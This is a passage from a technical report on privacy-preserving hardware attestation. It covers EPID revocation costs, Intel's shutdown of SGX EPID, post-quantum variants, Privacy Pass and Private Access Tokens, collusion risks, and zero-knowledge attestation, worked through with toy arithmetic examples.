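However, the device would send 8 every time it met this entry. Jeudy and Sanders (2026) explain in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* that such a value would make the device traceable. It would be worse than a basename, because many verifiers may use the same revocation list, and all of them would see the same 8.

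The device picks a new $x$ each time, so it sends different numbers. On Monday it sends 18, 3 and 6. On Tuesday it picks $x = 4$ and sends 3, 13 and 2. At realistic sizes, nobody knows a practical way to tell that both sets came from the same device. This proof is slightly weaker than a true zero-knowledge proof, as Brickell and Li acknowledge, because the signer's anonymity depends on the assumption that nobody can distinguish $W$ from a random number. The unlinkability of DAA's tags depends on the same assumption.

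### Why the cost grows with the list

The device has to repeat this work for every entry each time it signs, and the verifier has to check all of it. In the 2007 scheme, each listed signature requires about six exponentiations from the device and about as many from the verifier. Entries from the issuer need only about two each, because they all have the same base and the device can use one $x$ for the whole list.

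The 2010 version uses elliptic curves and reduces the basic signature from 2,800 bytes to 257, not counting any proofs about the list. For each listed signature, the device computes three exponentiations and the verifier two. If the device combines the proofs, it computes two and the verifier one. Brickell and Li give times of under 20 milliseconds for signing and under 10 milliseconds for each listed signature. At 10 milliseconds per entry, a list of 100 would add a second and a list of 1,000 would add ten. The device can do most of this computation before it has the message to sign, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

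Brickell and Li considered this acceptable because they expected revocation to be rare. EPID authenticates the device, not its user, so nobody needs to revoke a laptop because it was sold or stolen. The only reason to revoke a device is that somebody has extracted its key, which should require a physical attack on the chip.

That argument is weaker if a scheme also expels people for breaking a rule. The 2007 paper discusses driving licences with EPID chips, and says most revocations there would probably be administrative, for example because a licence has expired. It describes a method for such cases that needs less computation. The chip is still trustworthy, so it can compare its secret with the list and sign a statement that it isn't listed. This takes one exponentiation per listed signature, or one for the issuer's entire list. The method doesn't work against an extracted key, because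 a thief's software would sign a false statement.

If the list still grows too long, Brickell and Li suggest that the issuer divide devices into smaller groups, each with its own list. In a group of 10,000, for example, revoking 2% of the members produces a list of 200. But the verifier learns which group a device belongs to, so the owner's anonymity set shrinks from every device the issuer has certified to at most 10,000.

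The issuer can instead start a new group. Each device proves that it belongs to the old group and is not on its lists, and then receives a new key. This clears the lists without making the groups smaller, but every device has to contact the issuer again, and any device that is switched off will miss the change.

### Why nobody can open a signature

Most group signature schemes handle revocation more simply. A manager can open any signature to identify who made it, then add that member's key to a list. Signers would not need to prove anything about old signatures.

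Brickell and Li rejected this because the manager could open anyone's signatures at any time without the owner finding out. In EPID, the manager can act against a device only by adding an entry to a list that the device can see. Brickell and Li argue that if a device isn't on the list, its owner can be sure that nobody is tracing them, not even the issuer or the manager. In their comparison of EPID with DAA, ordinary certificates and group signatures, only EPID lets members check whether they have been revoked.

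A device's anonymity depends on who controls the revocation list. A device refuses to sign if the list contains one of its earlier signatures, and the verifier can see the refusal. Suppose a website saves a signature from Monday and sends every visitor on Tuesday a list containing only that signature. The visitor whose device refuses is the one who came on Monday. The website could also search many saved signatures by listing half of them, then half of those that could still match, and so on. If a device kept responding, ten lists would be enough to find its signature among about 1,000.

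Brickell and Li prevent websites from doing this by having the device ignore any list unless a recognised revocation authority has signed it. The owner then has to trust the authority to list only devices that deserve it. A government could pressure the authority, and the slides propose using revocation for government watch lists. An identity card would give its issuer a tag when the holder received the card. If the holder later went on a watch list, the authority would publish the tag, and card readers would use the watch list as a revocation list. The holder would find out only if the card told them, at a time set by a policy built into the card. Brickell and Li suggest that the card could set a maximum delay.

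Jeudy and Sanders prefer to let each service keep its own list, so that the service can exclude a misbehaving visitor without asking an authority. They prove that their scheme remains secure even if the list is constructed maliciously. But their definition of anonymity, like Brickell and Li's, covers only devices that are not on the list. A service that controls its own list could therefore use refusals to recognise people. To prevent this, the owner's software would need to limit which lists it answers, or how often it answers them.

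### From billions of chips to a closed service

EPID reached far more devices than most anonymous cryptography. Intel began putting EPID keys in its chipsets in 2008 and reported in 2016 that it had shipped 2.4 billion of them. The International Organization for Standardization also adopted the scheme as a standard. TPM 2.0 includes the TPM's part of signing, but the slides describe this as EPID without signature revocation.

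EPID's most prominent use was in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which create trusted execution environments called enclaves. EPID allowed an enclave to prove that it was running on a genuine Intel platform without identifying the platform. *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID* (EL Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues, 2019) describes EPID as a fundamental part of SGX's security.

On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down its EPID attestation service for SGX. It said that many products that used the service had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes, and that it had chosen to focus on newer products, which support only ECDSA attestation. It did not cite a flaw in EPID or the burden of its revocation lists. Intel directed users either to run ECDSA attestation themselves, with a set of tools called Data Center Attestation Primitives, or to use Intel Tiber Trust Authority, a commercial service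 that checks attestations for them.

This explains why Intel closed the old service, but not why it had stopped building EPID into new products.

### What the replacement reveals

ECDSA is an ordinary elliptic-curve signature scheme in which each signer has its own public key. Despite the similar name, it has none of ECDAA's privacy features.

In SGX's version, each platform has a certification key that is unique to it, and Intel issues a certificate for the public half. This key vouches for the key that signs the platform's quotes. Besides the public key, the certificate contains:

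- a Platform Provisioning ID, which is unique to the platform
- a code for the type of processor and platform
- the security version numbers of the processor's protected components, which show how up to date they are.

Although the certificate does not name the owner, it works as a permanent serial number, much as an endorsement key would, because a verifier normally receives it along with the quote.

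How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. On a cloud server, the certificate identifies the cloud company's hardware, which many customers may share, and a customer renting space there may want to know which server it is. On a personal laptop, the certificate would identify the owner's machine.

Revocation becomes much easier, however. The issuer publishes the serial numbers of certificates it no longer trusts, and the verifier checks whether the certificate it received is on the list. The device doesn't have to prove anything about other people's signatures, and honest devices' signatures don't get longer as the list grows.

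### Versions that could survive a quantum computer

EL Kassem and colleagues note that EPID, as Intel deployed it, would be insecure against a large quantum computer. Researchers have designed several replacements, but these produce very large signatures.

*Post-Quantum EPID Signatures from Symmetric Primitives* (Boneh, Eskandarian and Fisch, 2019) uses only hash functions and block ciphers, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum attacks. Each signature is over 200 MB. A second version reduces this to about 5 MB, but every existing device has to repeat the join procedure whenever a new one is added, which would be impractical for a growing group.

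EL Kassem and colleagues used lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In lattice-based schemes, a device hides its secret by adding a small random error to a calculation. A toy example uses only remainders after division by 101. A device with the secret 7 multiplies it by the public number 20 to get 140, which leaves a remainder of 39. It then adds an error of 1 and publishes the tag 40. To check whether a particular secret made this tag, a verifier repeats the multiplication without the error. The secret 7 gives 39, which is close to 40, while the secret 9 gives 79, which is not. Real schemes use long polynomials instead of these numbers.

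The device still has to randomise its answer for each list entry. In EL Kassem and colleagues' scheme, it sends three large, random-looking values per entry and proves that it calculated each correctly. According to Jeudy and Sanders, a signature is 854 MB with a 1,000-entry list, and signing and checking it take hundreds of seconds.

In 2024, Liqun Chen and colleagues published a hash-based scheme with much smaller signatures. Jeudy and Sanders report a signature size of about 11.8 MB for a list of 1,000, and a signing time of almost 90 seconds.

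Jeudy and Sanders's own scheme avoids most of the proofs. It randomises the list with numbers that anyone can calculate from a hash, so the verifier can do this without the device's help. The device sends one additional tag made with its secret. For each entry, it also sends a short value that the verifier uses to turn this tag into the right comparison. The device therefore needs to prove only a few facts about its secret, however long the list is.

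| Scheme | Method | Group size | List entries | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues | Hashes and block ciphers | About 1 billion | Not stated | 217 MB |
| EL Kassem and colleagues | Lattices | About 4 billion | 1,000 | 854 MB |
| Chen and colleagues | Hashes | About 1 trillion | 1,000 | 11.8 MB |
| Jeudy and Sanders | Lattices | About 4 billion | 1,000 | 5.3 MB |

These schemes can hide a device among billions of others, so the main obstacle is the length of the revocation list. Jeudy and Sanders's signature starts at about 118 KB and grows by roughly 5.3 KB per entry. It is 172 KB with ten entries, which a phone could easily send, but more than 500 MB with 100,000. Jeudy and Sanders calculated these sizes from the scheme's parameters and left implementation for future work. They expect it to be faster than the hash-based schemes but have no timings yet.

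### Why hardware has to change early

A processor sold in 2026 may still be in use in 2036. If its only anonymous attestation key relies on elliptic curves, the scheme has to remain secure for that whole period. Unlike a website, which can replace its signature algorithm with a software update, a chip can switch only if it has enough memory and speed for the new algorithm and its maker designed it to accept the change.

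A quantum computer would break revocation as well as privacy. An attacker could calculate the issuer's private key from its public key, then create any number of valid certificates. Each fake device would have a new secret, so revoking one would not stop the next. Verifiers would have to reject the whole group, including the honest devices.

Existing devices would also have to move to a new scheme before the old keys became unsafe. To issue a new certificate, the issuer has to know that the chip is genuine, and the chip would normally prove this with its old key. Once attackers can forge old keys, the issuer can no longer rely on that proof.

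Chip makers have to choose algorithms years before they know whether they will need them. The new TPM rules already require ML-DSA, which identifies the signer. The anonymous alternatives are still research designs with signatures of hundreds of kilobytes or more, so a maker choosing now has a strong practical reason to leave anonymity out.

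## How do Privacy Pass and Private Access Tokens separate the device check from the website?

DAA and EPID keep a device anonymous by using a special key in its chip, but chip makers have reasons to leave that key out. Privacy Pass doesn't need the key. The device identifies itself to one company, which inspects it and arranges for it to receive an anonymous token. The device can then redeem the token at a website that took no part in the inspection.

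Privacy Pass began as a way to spare people CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Many websites judge visitors partly by the reputation of their internet (IP) addresses, so people who used the anonymity network Tor kept having to solve CAPTCHAs. Someone who solved one received tokens that let them skip later ones. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, began supporting the protocol in 2017. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the current version in June 2024 as three documents. RFC 9576 describes the architecture, RFC 9577 covers how websites request and accept tokens, and RFC 9578 covers how devices obtain them.

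Private Access Tokens, which Apple introduced in 2022, use the same protocol but replace the CAPTCHA with a check on the device and its owner's account.

### Four roles

Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, divide the work among four roles:

- The client is the device or browser that wants to use a website.
- The attester inspects the client and vouches for it.
- The issuer signs tokens for clients that a trusted attester has approved.
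- The origin is the website, which requests a token and checks it.

The website trusts the issuer to sign only for approved clients, and the issuer trusts the attester to inspect them properly. The client trusts the attester not to pass on what it learns. The design assumes that the issuer and the website may both try to identify the client.

Privacy Pass uses the word "attester" for the party that checks a device's statement, whereas the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for attestation uses it for the device that makes the statement.

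### One token, from challenge to redemption

In *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*, Apple's Pauly (2022) introduced the system by signing in to the *Financial Times* website on two iPhones. The one running iOS 15 showed a CAPTCHA, but the one running iOS 16 signed in without one because it had done the following in the background.

1. **Challenge.** The phone requests a page. The website replies with a challenge that contains the type of token it wants, the issuer's name and, usually, its own name. The website learns what it would learn from any visit, including the phone's IP address unless a proxy hides it.
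2. **Blinding.** The phone picks a random nonce and combines it with a hash of the challenge. It then disguises the result, a step called blinding. Nobody else learns anything yet.
3. **Attestation.** The phone sends the blinded request to Apple, the attester. It also proves that it is a real Apple device, using certificates stored in its Secure Enclave, a built-in security processor. Apple checks that the owner's account is in good standing, and can refuse a device that requests tokens at an abnormal rate. Apple learns which device and account want a token, when, and from which issuer. It does not learn which website the token is for.
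4. **Signing.** Apple forwards the request to the issuer, which might be Cloudflare. The issuer learns that Apple has approved some client, but not which one, and it can't see the challenge. It signs the blinded request and sends it back through Apple.
5. **Unblinding.** The phone removes the disguise and now has a valid signature on its nonce and challenge. Neither Apple nor the issuer has seen this token.
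6. **Redemption.** The phone requests the page again and attaches the token. The website checks the signature, confirms that the token matches its challenge, and makes sure that nobody has spent the token before. It learns that the issuer signed a token for some approved client.

*Private Access Tokens*, by Cloudflare's Tatoris and Guerreiro, compares this with an ordinary CAPTCHA, whose provider learns which website the visitor is on, their IP address, details of their device and how they behave on the page. The provider can combine these with records from other websites to build a profile. Private Access Tokens divide much of this information between companies and make some of it unnecessary.

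Tatoris and Guerreiro also write that the manufacturer doesn't know the visitor's IP address. That is doubtful, because a server normally receives the address of any device that connects to it, and Davidson and colleagues list IP addresses among the things an attester may see. The claim would hold only if something hid the phone's address from Apple.

### How the issuer signs what it cannot see

Private Access Tokens use a blind version of RSA signatures. The issuer publishes two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the power $d$ and takes the remainder after division by $n$. Raising the result to the power $e$ and taking the remainder again gives the original number back, so anyone can check the signature.

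For a toy example, let $n = 3233$, $e = 17$ and $d = 2753$, and let 65 represent the token's contents.

1. The client picks a random blinding factor, 7. It computes $7^{17} \bmod 3233 = 2369$, multiplies that by 65, and gets 2034 after taking the remainder. It sends 2034 to the issuer.
2. The issuer computes $2034^{2753} \bmod 3233 = 883$ and returns 883.
3. The client divides by 7. In this arithmetic, that means multiplying by 462, because $7 \times 462 = 3234$, which leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 588.
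4. Anyone can check that $588^{17} \bmod 3233 = 65$, so 588 is a valid signature on 65.

The blinding factor comes out cleanly because the client raised it to the power $e$ before sending it. The issuer's signature cancels that power and leaves a single factor of 7:

$$(65 \times 7^{e})^{d} = 65^{d} \times 7 \pmod n$$

The issuer has seen 2034 and 883, while the website sees 65 and 588. If the two compare records, they can't tell whether this token came from that request, because the request fits other tokens just as well. A client with the number 1752 and the blinding factor 2058 would also have sent 2034. For any token the website might show the issuer, some blinding factor would have produced the same request.

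This protection is stronger than the unlinkability of DAA's tags, which depends on a calculation being too hard to perform. Davidson and colleagues require an issuing protocol to hide the token's contents however much computing power an attacker has. A quantum computer that could link old DAA signatures would therefore not help anyone match a token to its request. It could still calculate the issuer's private key and forge new tokens, so issuers would need to switch to a different signature scheme, which they could do through software updates.

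In the toy version, a cheat could forge a signature without contacting the issuer by starting with the number 2, computing $2^{17} \bmod 3233 = 1752$, and presenting 2 as a signature on 1752. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, specifies that for real tokens $n$ has 2,048 bits and the issuer signs a padded hash of the token's contents. The cheat can still choose a signature and compute the number it signs, but has no practical way to find a token whose padded hash is that number.

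### Tokens that only the issuer can check

Celi and colleagues define a second type of token, based on a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function (VOPRF). A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an input into an output that looks random. In a VOPRF, the issuer computes the function without seeing the client's input (oblivious) and proves that it used the right key (verifiable).

Another toy example uses remainders after division by 23, as in the earlier sections. The issuer's secret key is 6, and its public key is $2^6 = 18$. The client hashes the token's contents to a number, here 3.

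1. The client picks a random exponent, 4, and sends $3^4 = 12$.
2. The issuer raises this to the power of its key and returns $12^6 = 9$. It also sends a Schnorr proof that the exponent that turns 12 into 9 is the same one that turns 2 into 18.
3. The client checks the proof. It then undoes the exponent 4 by computing $9^3 = 16$. This works because exponents repeat every 11 steps and $4 \times 3 = 12$, which is 1 more than 11.

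The client now holds 16, which equals $3^6$, without having received the key or revealed the 3 to the issuer. In the real protocol, which uses an elliptic curve, the client hashes this result to make the last part of the token.

Checking the token means computing $3^6$ again, which requires the secret key. A website that accepts these tokens must therefore hold the issuer's key or ask the issuer to check each one. With blind RSA, anyone who has the public key can check a token, so a website can use an issuer without asking permission. VOPRF tokens are smaller, at 146 bytes for a complete token compared with 354 bytes for blind RSA. Apple chose blind RSA for iOS 16, according to its developer note *Challenge* (2022).

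### The attester still sees the device

A DAA verifier checks the chip's signature directly, without learning which chip made it. In Privacy Pass, the website learns even less about the device, but only because an attester has already inspected it. Apple's attester sees which device it is checking and whose account is on it.

An iPhone also has to contact Apple again whenever it needs more tokens, so Apple can count its requests and record their times. A TPM identifies itself to its DAA issuer only once, when it joins, and can then sign for years without contacting the issuer again.

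Apple's role therefore resembles that of the privacy CA, which also identified each device before approving it. But the privacy CA signed a temporary key that the verifier later saw, so the two could identify the device by comparing records. With a blind signature, the website, the issuer and Apple have no number in common to compare.

Because the attester can identify each device, it can exclude one without a signature revocation list. Apple stops approving the device's requests. Tokens that the device has already received remain usable until it spends them or the issuer's key expires.

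A flaw that affects a whole class of devices is harder to contain. An issuer may trust several attesters, and the website cannot tell which of them approved a given client. Davidson and colleagues warn that if attackers fool one attester, websites can no longer trust any token from that issuer, including those that honest clients obtained through a different attester. The issuer can drop the broken attester until the flaw is fixed, but this also shuts out the attester's honest clients.

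Basic tokens convey a single bit of information, which is whether the token is valid, according to IETF's *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026). The draft proposes tokens that also carry information visible to everyone involved. This would make them more useful, but each added bit can double the number of groups into which the tokens divide clients. Ten bits could create 1,024 groups, each with a much smaller anonymity set.

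### What happens when the parties collude

The blind signature works even if one company plays every role except the client. The rest of the protection depends on the companies not combining what they know about times, IP addresses and accounts.

| Who pools records | What they know together | Can they connect a device to a visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Attester and issuer | The device, the account, and when it requested a token | Not normally, because neither sees the visit. If the issuer serves only one website, they know which website it was. |
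| Issuer and website | The visit, and when the issuer signed tokens | They may match a visit to a request by timing, but the request doesn't identify the device. |
| Attester and website | The device, the account and the visit | Possibly, by comparing times and IP addresses. |
| All three | All of the above | Possibly, in the same way. |

Pauly says Apple requires each issuer to work with at least hundreds of servers, and the first row explains why. The attester has to know which issuer to contact, so it could identify the website if that issuer had only one customer.

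The second row holds only if the client's requests go through the attester or a proxy. If the client contacts the issuer directly, the issuer sees its IP address and can look for the same address in the website's records. A dishonest issuer could also give certain people different keys, which a later section discusses.

Privacy is most at risk when the attester and the website combine what they know, because the attester knows who the person is and the website knows what that person did. Davidson and colleagues assume that colluding parties share everything they know, though they do not describe a deployment in which one company plays only these two roles.

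Timing works better when the website's challenge includes a fresh random value, called a redemption context, because the phone must then fetch a new token. If the website sends its challenge at 10:00:00 and receives the token a second later, the phone must have requested the token during that second. If the issuer handles a million requests an hour, around 280 devices will have made one in a typical second. If it handles 60 an hour, probably only one device did. A matching IP address would narrow the search even among the 280.

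Caching makes it much harder for colluding companies to use timing to link a device to a website visit. If the website leaves the redemption context empty, the phone can fetch several tokens in advance and spend them hours later. The website then has to remember every spent token until the issuer's key expires, or someone could use the same one twice. The token also shows only that the device passed the check at some earlier time. A fresh challenge gives the website the best evidence, but it also makes the device easiest to link to the visit.

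Websites can use cached tokens to track people. *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024) explains that if a phone saves tokens tied to a particular challenge, the website can recognise it when the phone uses them. The paper recommends that the phone discard such tokens when its owner clears cookies, and in some cases when it changes networks.

A website can still track visitors by their IP addresses unless a proxy hides them. *Private Access Tokens*, by Iyengar and Foote of Fastly, acknowledges this problem and suggests services such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay as a remedy. Fastly, which like Cloudflare delivers websites for other companies, helped to develop the system.

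### Which guarantees need separate companies?

Stopping the issuer from recognising its own signature doesn't require separate companies. Eric Rescorla, who wrote the specification for the web encryption protocol TLS 1.3, notes in Educated Guesswork's *Private Access Tokens, also not great* that the attester, issuer and website can all be the same entity.

Davidson and colleagues say that arrangement requires the client to separate obtaining a token from spending it, in time by using cached tokens or in space by using an anonymising service. They also advise against any check that identifies the client, such as an account login. Apple's check identifies the client, so it needs an attester separate from the website.

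In practice, the roles are often split between just two companies. When a website uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare can request the token, issue it and check it, while Apple inspects the device. The owner's privacy then depends on Apple and Cloudflare not combining their records. The standard does not specify how to enforce this, so enforcement depends on the companies' promises, their contracts and the law.

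None of those would necessarily stop a court from ordering both companies to hand over their records. In the Stokes case, investigators matched time-stamped records from several companies in much the same way. Matching them here would depend on how long Apple and the other company keep their logs and how precise the timestamps are.

Apple's proxy, iCloud Private Relay, also relies on some of the companies already involved. Cloudflare runs infrastructure for it, and Iyengar and Foote write that it also uses a Fastly service. More generally, Davidson and colleagues warn that meaningful privacy requires a limited number of attesters and issuers, which concentrates power in those few.

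### Apple's deployment since iOS 16

Apple released iOS 16 on 12 September 2022 with Private Access Tokens built in. Cloudflare and Fastly were the first issuers, and Apple said others would be able to register. The feature appears in the phone's settings as Automatic Verification. According to Apple's *About Automatic Verification*, it is on by default and works only if the owner has signed in to an Apple Account. Turning it off on one device turns it off on all the owner's devices.

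Most owners will never notice the challenges, because the phone responds without asking them, as long as the app that receives the challenge is in the foreground. Apple makes the tokens available through its own networking software, which Safari uses. When Rescorla wrote about the system in 2023, every browser on the iPhone had to use Apple's browser engine, so the tokens worked in all of them. On the Mac, Chrome and Firefox used their own networking code, so the tokens did not work in those browsers.

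Cloudflare made adoption easy for websites by adding the tokens to Managed Challenge, a feature that decides how to test a suspicious visitor. It said that more than 65% of its customers already used this feature. Before iOS 16 came out, Tatoris and Guerreiro predicted that the tokens would eliminate nearly 100% of the CAPTCHAs that Cloudflare showed to people with supported devices.

The system was still in use in August 2026, when Cloudflare's developer documentation described Apple's tokens as a current way to reduce CAPTCHAs. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how many of Apple's tokens are used. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post from April, reports that Privacy Pass handles billions of tokens a day, but many of those aren't used to check a device for a website. Cloudflare also uses the tokens to let people into privacy proxies,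 including Private Relay and Microsoft's Edge Secure Network, and checks a token each time somebody visits a website through its proxy service.

The total shows that blind tokens can work at a very large scale. It is much weaker evidence that billions of device checks would work, because the attester's inspection of a device is a separate task from signing a token.

### The choice of check decides who gets in

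Rescorla's main point is that Privacy Pass conveys only that a client satisfied the attester. The protocol is the same whether the client solved a CAPTCHA, logged in to an account or proved that it was an iPhone. Its privacy protections don't make the check fair or reasonable.

The website decides which issuers to accept, the issuer decides which attesters to trust, and the attester decides what to check. The browser determines which issuers and attesters it works with. In Apple's system, Apple controls both the browser and the attester, so a person needs an Apple device and an Apple account. Rescorla considers this a fairly good way to tell people from bots, but it excludes everyone who hasn't bought an Apple product. Anyone can try to solve a CAPTCHA, although Pauly points out that CAPTCHAs also shut out some people with disabilities or language barriers.

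An issuer can reduce this unfairness by accepting several kinds of check. Davidson and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could also trust an attester that uses CAPTCHAs, so that people without approved hardware can still get tokens. But the website can't tell which check a client passed, so a token gives no more assurance than the easiest check. A compliance check on processors could not accept CAPTCHAs as an alternative, because solving a puzzle doesn't show what a processor is doing.

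Apple instructs websites not to block the main page for devices without tokens. Pauly and colleagues go further and suggest that clients sometimes ignore a challenge on purpose and that websites sometimes don't send one, which would force websites to keep an alternative working for devices without tokens. Skipping challenges also makes sense only where the token is optional. If a rule required every device to pass, a website could not admit a device that had ignored the challenge.

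Rescorla worries that as more devices can produce tokens, websites might start refusing visitors without them or giving those visitors endless CAPTCHAs. When only Apple's customers have tokens, a website that turns everyone else away loses most of its visitors. If Android and Windows offered something similar, the website would lose only a small minority. He credits Kate Hudson with the observation that good privacy makes this exclusion more likely. People would object if every website made them log in with a Google account, but an invisible, anonymous token gives them less to object to.

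Some companies are now trying to change who performs the check. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Websites that already have good reason to believe a user is human would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present to other sites. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) accepts that websites have valid reasons to block bots, but objects that people who use private windows, VPNs or defences against fingerprinting run into registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. PACT would remove the need for approved hardware, but a token would then be evidence that some website recognises the user, not evidence about the device.

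## What can zero-knowledge attestation hide that the other schemes reveal?

Intel's current SGX attestations come with a permanent platform identifier, and some TPM makers have dropped the anonymous signatures that could have replaced such identifiers. Zero-knowledge attestation works with these chips. The chip signs its usual, identifying attestation, but the owner's computer keeps that attestation private and sends the verifier only a proof that it holds a valid attestation satisfying the verifier's rule.

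A zero-knowledge proof can hide the chip, its software and even its manufacturer from the verifier without showing them to anyone else. DAA, by contrast, hides the chip but reveals its issuer, and the quotes the chip signs afterwards still contain measurements of the owner's software. Privacy Pass hides the device from the website but shows it to an attester.

How much zero-knowledge attestation hides in practice depends on the verifier's rule. If the verifier accepts only one version of one operating system, a successful proof reveals that the owner is running that version.

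### What the device has to prove

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), an ordinary attestation has to pass checks on its signature, measurement and nonce. Compliance would also require checking that the device has not been revoked. In the zero-knowledge version, the device proves that its hidden attestation would pass all four checks.

| The device proves that | It keeps secret | The verifier knows |
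|---|---|---|
| Its certificates lead back to an accepted manufacturer | The certificates and the device's public key | The manufacturer's root key and today's date |
| Its measurement is on the approved list | The measurement | The approved list |
| Its serial number is not on the revocation list | The serial number | The revocation list |
| Its chip signed this verifier's nonce | The signature | The nonce |

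The proof must use the same hidden attestation in every row. Otherwise, a cheater could combine one laptop's certificate with another's approved measurement.

Even the expiry date on a digital credential can let websites link a person's visits, as Frigo and shelat (2024) point out in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*. The device should therefore keep the date secret and prove only that it has not passed.

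Comparing the measurement with every entry on a long list would make the proof slow. A common solution is a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, is left. For four approved measurements:

$$\text{root} = H(\,H(m_1 \,\|\, m_2) \,\|\, H(m_3 \,\|\, m_4)\,)$$

A device with the measurement $m_3$ needs only $m_4$ and $H(m_1 \,\|\, m_2)$ to recalculate the root. It does this inside the proof, so the verifier learns that the root is correct but not which measurement the device used. With a million entries, the device calculates only about 20 hashes.

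*Proof of Cloud* (2025) suggests using a Merkle tree to protect cloud customers, because a cloud server's certificates often reveal its region. The server would prove that its certificates lead back to some approved cloud provider. The main obstacle would probably be persuading providers to publish the necessary lists.

A Merkle tree can handle revocation too. If the issuer sorts the revoked serial numbers, a device can prove that its own number isn't on the list by proving that it falls between two neighbouring entries. This takes only slightly more work as the list grows, whereas an EPID device needs a separate proof for every listed signature. But the issuer must know which serial number to revoke. Nobody can recover that number from an anonymous proof, so if a verifier catches a device cheating and has only its proof, EPID can revoke the device but this method can't.

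### Who decides which software is acceptable?

*Privacy preserving remote attestation protocol* (George, 2021) describes a way to hide the software log that accompanies an ordinary attestation. The device disguises each entry and uses Schnorr proofs to convince the verifier that the disguised entries match what is running.

Property-based attestation goes further by letting a device prove that its configuration has a required property without revealing the configuration itself. For example, a laptop could prove that it encrypts its disk without showing which operating system it uses.

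*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces the idea to two 2004 proposals. Haldar, Chandra and Franz suggested that a trusted virtual machine could report on the properties of the programs it runs. Sadeghi and Stüble argued that verifiers care about a program's properties, and that a hash identifies the program but doesn't guarantee anything about what it does.

In 2006, Liqun Chen, one of DAA's inventors, and her colleagues published a protocol in which a trusted third party certifies acceptable configurations and the device proves that it has one of them. Their 2008 version removes the third party. The device and the verifier agree on a public list of configurations, and the device proves that its own is on the list. But somebody still has to inspect each configuration before adding it, so the protocol still depends on trusting whoever does the inspection.

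Whoever keeps the list decides which software passes, so a manufacturer could approve only its own. Every update also changes the measurement, so a laptop that installs a security fix could fail the check until the list includes the new measurement. If someone compiles their own operating system, its measurement might never be added.

Independent experts can do some of the checking. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), skilled users can work out for themselves what measurement a TEE program should have and publish it for everyone else. This requires the source code and a build process that gives the same result each time. A matching measurement shows only which source code produced the program, so somebody still has to judge the code.

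For AI models, the verifier may depend even more on an authority. *PAL\*M* (2026) applies property attestation to large generative models and notes that the verifier must get its reference values from a trusted authority because, unlike in standard attestation, it can't recompute them.

Imamura's own proposal replaces the human certifier with automated audits of secret source code:

1. A program inside a TEE compiles the code. The TEE signs a statement that links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program.
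2. Another program inside a TEE audits the same code, and the TEE signs a statement that links the hash of the source code to the results.
3. The verifier checks that both statements contain the same source hash, and that the device is running the program with the stated measurement.

The verifier never sees the source code, but it must be able to inspect the compiling and auditing programs. Imamura tested the auditing step by running a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script inside an SGX enclave, which is far simpler than auditing an operating system. A developer could run many audits and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that verifiers specify which audits they require.

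This method hides the vendor's code but not the device's identity, so anonymity would require a separate proof. Someone would also have to decide what satisfies a rule, for example which combinations of firmware and software enforce a cap on AI training.

### Turning a check into arithmetic

The Schnorr proofs in the earlier sections handle one kind of equation. To prove that a whole attestation passes a check, the device must break the check into many small equations, called constraints.

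Suppose a rule requires firmware version 5 or later, and the newest version is 8. The device has version 7 and wants to keep that secret. It writes its version as $v = 5 + a + 2b$ and proves that

$$a(a-1) = 0, \qquad b(b-1) = 0$$

The last two equations force $a$ and $b$ to be 0 or 1, so $v$ must be 5, 6, 7 or 8. The device uses $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A device with version 4 would need $a + 2b = -1$, which is impossible.

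Some checks require far more constraints than others. SHA-256, a standard hash function, operates on individual bits, which is quick on a processor but hard to express as multiplication. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) gives a figure of about 25,000 constraints for one SHA-256 calculation, compared with about 250 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for these proofs. Existing chips and certificates use standard hashes, so proofs about them need the larger number of constraints.

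The verifier can't check every constraint itself, because doing so would reveal the secrets. Frigo and shelat use sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a very long sum with a few random questions. In a toy example, $g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy$, and the prover claims that the four values of $g$, with $x$ and $y$ each set to 0 or 1, add up to 11.

1. The prover adds the values for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, leaving $x$ open, and sends the result, $5x + 3$. The verifier tries $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
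2. The verifier picks a random value for $x$, say 4, which turns $5x + 3$ into 23. The prover sends $g(4, y) = 8 + 7y$. The verifier tries $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, gets 8 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 23.
3. The verifier picks a random value for $y$, say 5, which turns $8 + 7y$ into 43. It calculates $g(4, 5)$ itself, and also gets 43.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a different first formula. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks $x$ at random from a huge range of numbers, the false formula will almost certainly disagree with the true one there. The reduction in work is much greater at realistic sizes. With 20 variables, the sum has about a million terms, but the prover and verifier need only 20 rounds.

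In the full system, the prover hides its answers in commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, instead of sending them openly. It then uses a second proof system, Ligero, to show that the sealed answers would pass every check.

### Proving age from an ordinary driving licence

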